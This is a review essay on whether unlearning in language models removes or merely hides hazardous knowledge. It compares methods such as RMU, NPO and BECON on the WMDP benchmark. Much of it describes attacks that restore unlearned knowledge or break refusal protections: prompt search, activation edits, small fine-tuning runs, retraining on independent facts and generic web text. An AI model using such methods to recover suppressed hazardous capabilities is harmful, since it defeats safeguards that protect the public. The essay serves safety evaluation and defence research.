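# Does language model unlearning only hide knowledge? The counter-evidence and the limits of the claim

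## What unlearning is meant to do and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that knowledge can range from one person's biography to the expert literature on dangerous viruses. Current methods can stop a model from answering ordinary questions on such topics, but researchers disagree about whether these methods remove the knowledge or leave it in the model, where ordinary questions no longer reach it.

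### Why developers unlearn

Privacy and copyright were the first reasons for unlearning. Language models memorize parts of their training text and can reproduce them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers and the Harry Potter novels as examples. It also cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which require companies to delete a person's information on request. A company that has already trained a model on that information needs some way to comply.

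Removing hazardous knowledge is a newer motive for unlearning, and most of the debate over whether unlearning hides or removes knowledge concerns it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that unlearning gives stronger protection, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal what it does not know. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that an unlearned model should remain unable to show the unwanted behaviour when people try to extract the knowledge, in novel situations such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest dataset. It warned that unlearning methods often fail to meet this standard.

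Deleting the offending documents and training again is the best approach in principle but often intractable in practice, according to Zhang and colleagues. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, say that removing hazardous material this way is impractical because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses so much text. Under a right to deletion, developers would have to retrain for every new request. Developers also can't simply find the relevant weights (the numbers that training sets) and erase them. According to Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, knowledge is spread across a model's weights and overlaps with other knowledge there, so targeted cuts tend to damage unrelated abilities.

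### Forgetting, keeping and hiding

An unlearning run needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. In privacy cases, the forget set is a known part of the training data. For hazardous knowledge, nobody has a complete list of what to remove, so researchers collect a sample of documents on the topic and rely on the forgetting to extend to the rest.

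Disruption is damage to abilities that unlearning should have preserved. An average score across many subjects can hide a lot of disruption in subjects close to the target. Li and colleagues used unlearning to target hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The model's average on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, the chance level, and the model showed almost no knowledge of introductory virology.

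The central distinction is between obfuscation, which makes knowledge hard to reach but leaves it in the weights, and removal, which changes the weights so that nobody can recover the knowledge from them.

An unlearned model can score poorly on a test even though most of the knowledge is still in its weights. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Zephyr-7B whose score on a test of hazardous biology had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, not far above guessing. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on ten samples from the retain set, which does not overlap with the forget set, and the score rose to 61.6%. Ten unrelated passages cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialist questions, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

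Sometimes a change in the question is enough. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, illustrate this with the birthplace of one Wilhelm Wattenbach, which is Rantzau. Asked openly, an obfuscated model may answer "Berlin". Given a list of towns that includes Rantzau, it is still likely to pick the right one. (Sun and colleagues use "obfuscation" more narrowly, for methods that bury a fact under false or irrelevant ones. Łucki and colleagues use it in the wider sense above.)

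Researchers usually test whether knowledge is absent by comparing the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the target data. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as behaving like such a model. But the result of the comparison depends on which situations the evaluator tests. An unlearned model can match the reference on every question of a test and still differ from it after fine-tuning on ten samples.

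### Four standard methods

All four methods fine-tune the trained model against a loss, a number that training tries to lower. They differ in what the loss penalizes.

Gradient difference is the simplest. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text; this method raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

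The coefficient α sets how much weight preservation gets. When α is zero, only the first term remains, and the method is called gradient ascent. That term has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent alone soon makes a model output gibberish, because the updates stay just as large for examples the model has already unlearned. They call this catastrophic collapse.

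Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected ones, which come from the forget set:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\text{mean}\,\log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

Here r is the probability that the changing model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The mean runs over the forget set, and β is a positive constant. As the answer becomes improbable, r shrinks and the loss for that example levels off at zero, so the example has less effect on training. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. NPO reduces to gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Developers can add a retain loss to NPO as well.

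Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, leaves the model's answers aside and works on its hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. On forget-set text it pushes the hidden state h towards a fixed random direction u, scaled up by a constant c; on retain-set text it holds the hidden state near its original value:

$$L = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

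The first term applies to forget-set text and the second to retain-set text. Later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal whenever the hazardous topic comes up. When Li and colleagues introduced the method, they wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. They also reported that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the performance.

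Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, drop the random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, considered RMU's random vector unnecessary and its scaling constant laborious to tune. Their loss penalizes the new hidden state for pointing the same way as the original one:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\right)$$

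The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so this term stops pushing the directions apart once they reach a right angle. A second term keeps hidden states on retain-set text close to their original values. Zou and colleagues built the method to block harmful outputs in general, which is a wider aim than deleting a body of facts. They reported strong resistance to attack, but Schwinn (2024) suggests in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that this resistance may be overestimated.

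### The WMDP benchmark

Most tests of hazardous-knowledge unlearning use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with the unlearning method RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. They cover knowledge that leads up to, is related to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, but don't include instructions for making weapons. The writers also removed anything that domain experts flagged as sensitive.

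WMDP is therefore a proxy. To check how good a proxy it is, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. WMDP also comes with documents for the forget sets, including biology papers from PubMed and passages on offensive security from GitHub. For the retain set, Li and colleagues settled on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses these forget documents and this retain set.

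The test counts whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer. This gives an answer even for a model that would otherwise refuse, so refusal alone is not counted as a lack of knowledge. On this measure, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy in biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, and that of the larger Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7%.

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge that misuse requires, while a model with a high score need not be dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score is sound for a model that never learned the material, but an unlearned model may score low because the knowledge is hidden rather than removed. Evaluators therefore attack the model to try to recover the knowledge before they trust the score.

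### Kinds of attack

Shankar and colleagues classify attackers by their access. Black-box attackers can only send prompts, gray-box attackers also know something about the model's design or the unlearning procedure, and white-box attackers have the model itself. Li and colleagues designed RMU for the black-box case. They left later fine-tuning out of their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before deploying the model. That exclusion is not justified for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

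The attack budget consists of the data, training steps, computing power and search over settings that an attacker may use, along with access to the model. Post-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy on the unlearned facts after the strongest attack tried.

Prompt attacks change only the input. Li and colleagues ran an automated prompt search against Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a single processor. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to unlearned models, tuned it on six questions, and recovered much of the lost accuracy. The earlier failure therefore showed the limits of one attack on two questions.

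Other attacks leave the weights alone and alter the model's activations, the hidden states and other internal values it computes as it runs. Łucki and colleagues cancelled the shift that unlearning had produced in these values, and the RMU model returned to its original accuracy without any training. Li and colleagues only read the hidden states of an RMU model. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the right answers there, got barely above chance, and concluded that RMU does more than mask information. Deeb and Roger reply that such probes are too weak to detect what is present in the weights. The successful attacks on activations support this reply, because an attack that doesn't change the weights can only bring out knowledge that the weights still hold.

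Fine-tuning attacks, which many papers call relearning attacks, train the unlearned model further. If the training data relate to the forgotten topic, a recovery is ambiguous, because the model may have learned the knowledge again from those data. Using a very small dataset makes this less likely. Deeb and Roger address the problem with retraining on T (RTT), which trains the model on some of the unlearned facts and tests it on other, independent ones. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, as in the ten-sample experiment, avoids most of the ambiguity.

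Łucki and colleagues ran all of these against the same two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. The figures are accuracies on the biology part of WMDP, where the original model scores 64.4%.

| Attack | Budget | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Prompt | Search tuned on 6 questions | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| Change to activations | Both models, no training | 64.7% | 45.1% |
| Fine-tuning, related data | 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% |
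| Fine-tuning, unrelated data | 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% |

In every row, the NPO model recovered less of the unlearned knowledge than the RMU model, but unlearning had also disrupted it more. Its MMLU score was 52.1%, against 57.1% for the RMU model. With a larger budget of 1,000 retain-set samples, both models recovered the knowledge fully.

### Three positions

Łucki and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger, conclude from results like these that current unlearning mostly hides knowledge. If they are right, unlearning is more like refusal training than its name suggests, and a developer who releases an unlearned model's weights also releases the hidden knowledge.

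Other researchers hold that some methods do remove knowledge. Sun and colleagues, for example, claim this for their technique, which trains a model to give every option of a multiple-choice question about a person the same probability. After this training, their model declined to answer over 90% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget, and its uncertainty on probing questions was close to that of random choice. These results only show how the model answers questions. An RMU model also appears to have little of the targeted knowledge until someone fine-tunes it, so a claim of removal needs harder tests.

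The remaining position is that removal is a matter of degree. Shankar and colleagues distinguish behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops expressing the knowledge, from weakening of its internal representations and from true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, but methods can still differ in how much knowledge they leave behind and how hard it is for an attacker to recover it.

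## The case that unlearning only hides knowledge

The claim that unlearning only hides knowledge depends on what counts as removing it. Deeb and Roger define removal by what an observer could work out from the weights, and test for it with an attack called retraining on T (RTT). Their results for facts learned in pretraining are the best evidence that unlearning leaves most of the targeted knowledge in place. Three other studies from 2024 used different data in their attacks and reached the same conclusion.

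### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger use the example of the World Health Organization (WHO), which was founded in 1948. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training documents had given that year. A developer trains one model in each world, then uses unlearning to remove the founding year from both. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in a way that depends on the year.

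The formal version uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning fully removes the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

An observer who considers 1948 and 1949 equally likely is missing one bit of information. Zero mutual information means the unlearned weights supply none of that bit.

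The definition only works for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that has lost the WHO's founding year can still rule out that the WHO is a million years old, because it knows roughly what the WHO is. That knowledge doesn't help it choose between 1948 and 1949.

This standard is strict, since a method that left only a faint trace of the answer would fail it. So failing it doesn't show that a method merely hid the knowledge. Showing that requires an experiment that measures how much knowledge is left.

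### How retraining on T works

Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. The evaluator collects facts that the model knows and that are independent of each other. Someone who had all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, could not realistically work out the last one.
2. The evaluator divides the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearns both.
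3. The attacker receives the unlearned model and the facts in T, and fine-tunes the model on them.
4. The evaluator tests the model on V, which the attacker has never seen.

Training on T can bring back the answers in V because the same unlearning run acted on both sets. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to avoid or garble such answers, training on T weakens that tendency and makes the answers in V accessible again. If unlearning instead removed the facts in V, the model can still only guess at them after training on T.

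The test depends on the facts being independent. The original WMDP benchmark has two nearly identical questions about the purpose of one program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, the attack would teach the model the answer to both. Deeb and Roger therefore made a deduplicated version, dropping questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and questions that an automated measure rated as similar to others. This left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

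Independence also allows a bigger attack: RTT can train on hundreds of facts without giving away the answers.

### Results for facts learned in pretraining

Deeb and Roger ran most of their tests on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, using three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining. The Years set pairs 20th-century events with their dates. For the MMLU set, they regrouped the exam's subjects into ten categories with little shared content and used five as the retain set. The third set was a deduplicated version of WMDP. Each split held 157 facts. They put four splits (628 facts) in T and one in V, and averaged the results over two choices of V.

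They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option of a question. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. They set each method's strength so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

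Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The recovery rate on pretrained facts was above 88% for all the methods. In their abstract, Deeb and Roger describe this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but their formula divides by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The formula's comparison is fairer because both models have had the same training on the question format.

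The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge an attack recovers, because a model with no knowledge still guesses right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 80%, complete removal would still give a recovery rate of 31%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the model would score about 70% and regain 83% of the original's margin over chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

The result is also stronger evidence about some methods than others. Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy substantially before the attack. Training on false statements lowered it less, so its high recovery rate partly reflects that smaller drop.

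To test whether the 5% limit had kept unlearning from removing the facts, Deeb and Roger ran RMU on the Years set with less and less weight on preservation. Even when unlearning was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%, meaning the model had lost much of what it was supposed to keep, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after RTT.

They also attacked the RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so a faulty implementation of RMU can't explain the result. RTT also recovered facts from a model they had built to hide some birthdays and not others. RTT did much worse against two of the three methods when the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the 88% figure applies only to pretrained knowledge.

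### Why recovery shows that the knowledge was there

When an attacked model answers a question in V correctly, the answer may come from the attack data, a lucky guess or knowledge that was already in its weights. Guessing gets about 25% of questions right on a four-option test. If the attack data contain no clues to the answers, any accuracy above that must come from knowledge already in the weights.

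Information theory has an exact version of this argument, the data-processing inequality: no way of processing data can add information about something the data don't bear on. For a fixed T that gives no clue to Y, any attack A that uses only the unlearned weights and T satisfies

$$I(A_T(U(\theta));\,Y) \;\le\; I(U(\theta);\,Y)$$

The left side is what the attacked model reveals about the answer, and the right side is what the weights held before the attack. If the attacked model does far better than chance, the left side is well above zero, so the right side is too.

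The weak point is the assumption that learning the facts in T doesn't help a model guess those in V. Deeb and Roger tested this with made-up birthdays of fictional people. They ran RTT on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its accuracy on V never rose above 31.2%, so learning some birthdays helped little with the others. They had no such control for the pretrained facts, because Llama 3 had already learned them, so the independence of T and V there depends on how they built the datasets.

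A small leak would not change the conclusion, however. If the weights no longer held the knowledge, T would have to imply most of the answers in V to produce the observed recovery. But training a model on one MMLU fact, that a certain type of electrical meter needs high resistance in one of its circuits, doesn't teach it another, about which political leaders count as transformational.

### Ten samples, and a comparison with safety training

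The ten-sample attack by Łucki and colleagues gives the models even less opportunity to learn anything new. At their settings, training on ten samples of general biology updates the weights thirty times. The attack also restored the hidden knowledge with hardly any damage to the models' other knowledge, lowering their MMLU scores by less than two percentage points.

They also asked whether unlearning does anything that ordinary safety training doesn't. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another and, as used here, doesn't try to delete anything. They had GPT-4 write questions from the WMDP documents, then trained Zephyr-7B to prefer a refusal over the correct answer whenever the topic was hazardous.

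The DPO model scored 27.9% on WMDP's biology questions, lower than either of the unlearned models. WMDP's scoring is meant to keep refusals from lowering the score, but refusal training still brought it almost to chance. A score near chance is therefore not evidence that a method has removed knowledge.

Attacks recovered less knowledge from the DPO model, which was trained only to refuse, than from the RMU model, but more than from the NPO model. After being fine-tuned on ten retain-set samples, the DPO model scored 57.0%, against 61.6% for RMU and 52.7% for NPO. The order was the same when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on five forget-set samples, altered the activations, searched for a prompt, or deleted the 0.9% to 2.4% of weights that they had identified as responsible for the low scores.

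RMU did better in one test, in which Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the models' intermediate layers. This worked best on the DPO model, while accuracy on the RMU model stayed close to chance. The comparison is also uneven because DPO disrupted the model more. The DPO model scored 49.7% on MMLU, lower than either unlearned model.

Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods are no different in kind from safety training. They made a partial exception for NPO, which they said "shows signs of deep unlearning". But their 1,000-sample attack, which fully restored the NPO model's knowledge, did the same for the DPO model. On cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 42.6%, five forget-set samples brought the NPO and DPO models to the same 40.0%. (Unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity scores by much less to begin with, so these results are noisier.)

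### Web text and public articles

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, attacked with text that nobody had chosen for its subject. They unlearned WMDP from Zephyr-7B and from the chat version of Llama 3 8B. One of their methods was RMU and the other was LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. They then fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. These are the accuracies on WMDP biology:

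| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

All four models returned to about their original scores. Doshi and Stickland also unlearned biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles, and 100 steps were enough for recovery in most cases. Web text may include some biology, so this evidence is less conclusive than the ten-sample result, but a short run on general web pages seems unlikely to teach a model specialist virology.

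The scores after unlearning are below chance because Doshi and Stickland count a failure to answer as a wrong answer. When the LLMU version of Zephyr answered, it was right 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than the original. It may have answered mainly the easier questions, but a model that had lost the knowledge would not do so well on those either. Their prompt attacks were less effective than the largest reported gain, 1,750%, makes them sound. That gain took one model from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity, which is still below chance.

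Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used public information related to the forgotten topic to recover unlearned knowledge. They had GPT-4 write general background on the organisms and tools mentioned in 15 WMDP questions, then removed anything that answered one of the questions. After fine-tuning on this text, a model unlearned with gradient ascent could again write useful answers to hazardous questions. GPT-4 rated its answers 1.27 out of 10 on average before fine-tuning and 6.2 afterwards, close to the level before unlearning.

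Another of their experiments has the control that the WMDP tests lack. They used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and taught a small model, Phi-1.5, the authors' books before making it unlearn them. The attack data included the title of one book by each author, and the test questions were about the other titles. The unlearned model recovered titles for up to 40% of the questions, while a copy of Phi-1.5 trained on the attack data but never taught the other books recovered none.

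Hu and colleagues explain these results by arguing that gradient ascent and NPO make each word of a forget-set text less probable given the words before it, but can leave the associations between the words intact. To show this, they trained Llama 2 7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then retrained on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" became more probable too, although it appeared nowhere in the fragments. The model produced the pair again for every test prompt when it had occurred seven times in each list, but for none when it had occurred only once. On this account, fine-tuning brings back strong associations more easily than weak ones.

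In their experiments with gradient ascent on WMDP, English background text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 24.7% to 47.8%, and the same kind of text in German raised it to 43.8%, but gibberish left it at 25.1%. So the attack data don't have to contain the answers, but they do have to be meaningful text, at least for this method.

The other finding is that an attack can restore multiple-choice accuracy without producing usable written answers. Background text raised an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%. The score for its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24 out of 10, compared with 5.92 for the original, and most of the answers repeated a single token. Hu and colleagues got usable answers, scoring 4.84, only after they also reset the layer that RMU had corrupted. Łucki and colleagues likewise found that their best prompts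 recovered multiple-choice accuracy without always restoring normal conversation. In these cases the knowledge was still in the weights, but an attacker needed further work to use it.

### Which methods, models and data the studies cover

All four studies appeared between June and November 2024 and tested methods available at that time.

| Study | Unlearning methods | Models | Unlearned material | Attack data |
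|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, June | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU, KL minimization, SCRUB, relabelling | Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Phi-1.5 | WMDP, invented authors, Harry Potter, lists of names | Public background text, parts of the forget set |
| Łucki and colleagues, September | RMU, NPO (DPO for comparison) | Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia |
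| Deeb and Roger, October | Gradient difference, RMU, training on false statements | Llama 3 8B, Zephyr-7B | Years, MMLU, deduplicated WMDP, invented birthdays | 628 independent facts |
| Doshi and Stickland, November | LLMU, RMU | Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B | WMDP, Wikipedia biology | General web text |

KL minimization and SCRUB also keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Relabelling trains the model on harmless substitutes for the words in the forget set. In an appendix, Deeb and Roger also recovered the knowledge from a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning.

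All four studies attack RMU, use Zephyr-7B and use questions from WMDP, so their agreement is much stronger evidence about RMU than about unlearning in general. Only Hu and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues tested NPO. None of the models has more than eight billion weights. Łucki and colleagues cite one broader test from the same year, in which Zora Che and others found eight removal techniques vulnerable to standard attacks, to varying extents.

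Researchers still defend the claim that unlearning only hides knowledge. In a survey of papers up to mid-2026, Shankar and colleagues argue that gradient ascent starts a new course of training rather than reversing the original one, and that this leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Their survey deals mainly with gradient-based methods, as does nearly everything in the table.

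## Methods trained against a simulated attacker

Gradient difference, NPO and RMU train a model to do badly on the forget set, but their losses don't account for later fine-tuning, so it isn't surprising that fine-tuning undoes the unlearning. Several groups have since included a simulated attack in training. Their methods count against the claim that unlearning only hides knowledge, because at least one of the resulting models kept a low score under an attack that almost fully restored an ordinary unlearned model's score. So far, though, the protection has held only against attacks up to a certain size, and a model can resist fine-tuning while the knowledge is still in its weights.

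### The shared objective

Let A be a class of attacks, such as all weight changes below a certain size, and let a(θ) be the model that attack a produces from the weights θ. The developer looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{a \in A}\; P_{\text{forget}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\Big] + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

P is the model's performance on the forget set. The inner maximum picks the attack that restores the most knowledge, and the outer minimum picks weights from which even this attack restores little. The retain loss works as in ordinary unlearning.

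Deeb and Roger state the ideal for unlearning in the same form. In their version, the developer wants to minimize the highest accuracy on the held-out facts V that any attack using the facts in T can achieve. Nobody can compute that maximum, and training would have to recompute it at every update. Each method therefore uses a small class of attacks A that can be searched quickly, and usually approximates even that search. The methods differ mainly in which attacks A includes.

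### How each method simulates the attack

Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), which Rishub Tamirisa and others introduced in 2024, simulate the attack most literally. TAR adapts meta-learning, which finds weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, to look for weights from which the model relearns the forbidden material slowly. Each round of training copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much of the forbidden performance returns. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The class A consists of the fine-tuning runs that the developer chose to simulate, with their particular data, learning rates and numbers of steps. These runs have to be short because every update to the model includes at least one.

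Latent adversarial training, from Abhay Sheshadri and others (also 2024), leaves the weights alone during the simulated attack and shifts the hidden states. For a given text it searches for the shift δ, no larger than a limit ε, that does most to bring back the unwanted output:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; P_{\text{forget}}\big(h + \delta\big)$$

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer. An attacker who finds a good prompt or edits the activations also shifts hidden states, so one simulated shift can stand in for many such attacks.

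Sharpness-aware unlearning (Chongyu Fan and others, 2025) shifts the weights instead. It takes A to be all weight changes of length at most ρ and borrows its search from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that researchers originally designed to make models generalize better. If L_U is an unlearning loss, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the worst change within that distance is approximately one step uphill:

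$$\delta^{*} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_U(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_U(\theta)\rVert}$$

Each update computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights, which takes two gradient computations instead of the usual one. The aim is to reach a region where the loss is flat, so that small changes to the weights don't undo the unlearning.

A more recent method, BECON, comes from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Developers can add it to an existing unlearning loss such as NPO. Let L_H be the loss that an attacker would try to lower by fine-tuning, and g its gradient. BECON simulates one attack step of length ρ and penalizes the progress that the step makes:

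$$L_H(\theta) - L_H\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert g\rVert$$

The approximation holds for small ρ. It means the penalty pushes the gradient towards zero, so the first steps of an attack on the released model gain little.

BECON also tries to raise the condition number κ of the attacker's loss, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes along a direction. The most curved direction limits how large a step an attacker can take without overshooting, and steps of that size make slow progress along the flattest direction. In the textbook case, theory guarantees only that each step cuts the squared distance to the optimum by a fraction 1/κ, or 0.1% if κ is 1,000. Earlier work relied on this argument alone. Nguyen and colleagues object that this guarantee is only a minimum, and an attack may still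 move fast if the slope is steep where it starts. They add the plateau for this reason.

Calculating exact curvatures takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so BECON splits each batch into small groups, computes a gradient for each, and uses the largest and smallest squared gradient lengths as stand-ins for the extreme curvatures. The plateau term seems to account for most of the improvement. In one test on safety training, the curvature term alone lowered the share of harmful answers after an attack from 23.9% to 20.1%, the plateau term alone lowered it to 10.4%, and the two together lowered it to 3.7%.

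RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and others (2024), has the same purpose but doesn't use a simulated attacker. It adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text to hinder later training on that text.

### BECON on hazardous biology

Nguyen and colleagues unlearned the WMDP biology documents from Zephyr-7B twice, once with NPO and once with NPO plus BECON. They then fine-tuned both models on samples from the forget set. They measured unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.75.

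| Attack on forget-set samples | NPO | NPO with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Three epochs | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 60 samples | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The NPO model had scored 0.74 before the attack, which corresponds to 26% accuracy. Three epochs, or passes over the attack data, raised its accuracy to 51%, while the BECON model stayed at 26%. With 60 samples, the NPO model reached 63% and the BECON model 36%. Zephyr-7B scored 64% in earlier studies before any unlearning. If that is the right starting point, the attack restored nearly all of the NPO model's lost accuracy above chance, but little more than a quarter of the BECON model's. Some of the BECON model's gain may also come from answers it learned from the attack data, which came from the forget set.

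The comparison is fair because both models started from the same unlearning loss and faced the same attack. It is good evidence that susceptibility to relearning varies greatly with the unlearning method.

The attack was small, however. It used a single learning rate and updated the weights after every four samples, so 60 samples give fifteen updates per epoch. Łucki and colleagues needed 1,000 retain-set samples to restore their NPO model completely. Deeb and Roger trained on 628 facts and kept the best result from six learning rates and six epochs. An attack of either size would be a much harder test for BECON.

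### What happens when the budget grows

Larger attacks did weaken BECON in another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, on refusals. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and protected versions of it with BECON, TAR or RepNoise. The attacker then fine-tuned each model only on harmful questions and answers, using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights. The figures are the percentages of answers to 699 malicious questions that an automatic classifier judged harmful.

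| Epochs | Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00001 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

BECON does far better than the other two methods under the mildest attacks. After 100 epochs, or five epochs at the highest learning rate, the three methods are within about three points of each other. Between these extremes, RepNoise does better than BECON at 20 epochs and at a learning rate of 0.00005. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are not meaningful. Booster, an earlier defence that also penalizes the gain from one simulated gradient step, did slightly better than BECON at five of the six epoch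 counts that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

An attacker doesn't need much computing power to break these defences. Five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 did almost as much to BECON as fifty epochs at a tenth of that rate, with a tenth of the computation. A simplified model by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, suggests why. They treat the attacker's loss as quadratic near the original weights, so that each direction has a fixed curvature λ. After T steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the share of the unlearning change that remains along that direction is roughly

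$$e^{-\eta \lambda T}$$

Only the product of learning rate and number of steps matters here, so an attacker can trade one for the other until the learning rate becomes too high for stable training. A defence that halves the curvature λ doubles the steps the attacker needs, but it doesn't make the change permanent unless λ is zero. The real results follow this pattern only loosely. RepNoise fits it worst, reaching 43.4% after fifty epochs but 54.5% after five epochs at a higher learning rate, which should have been equivalent.

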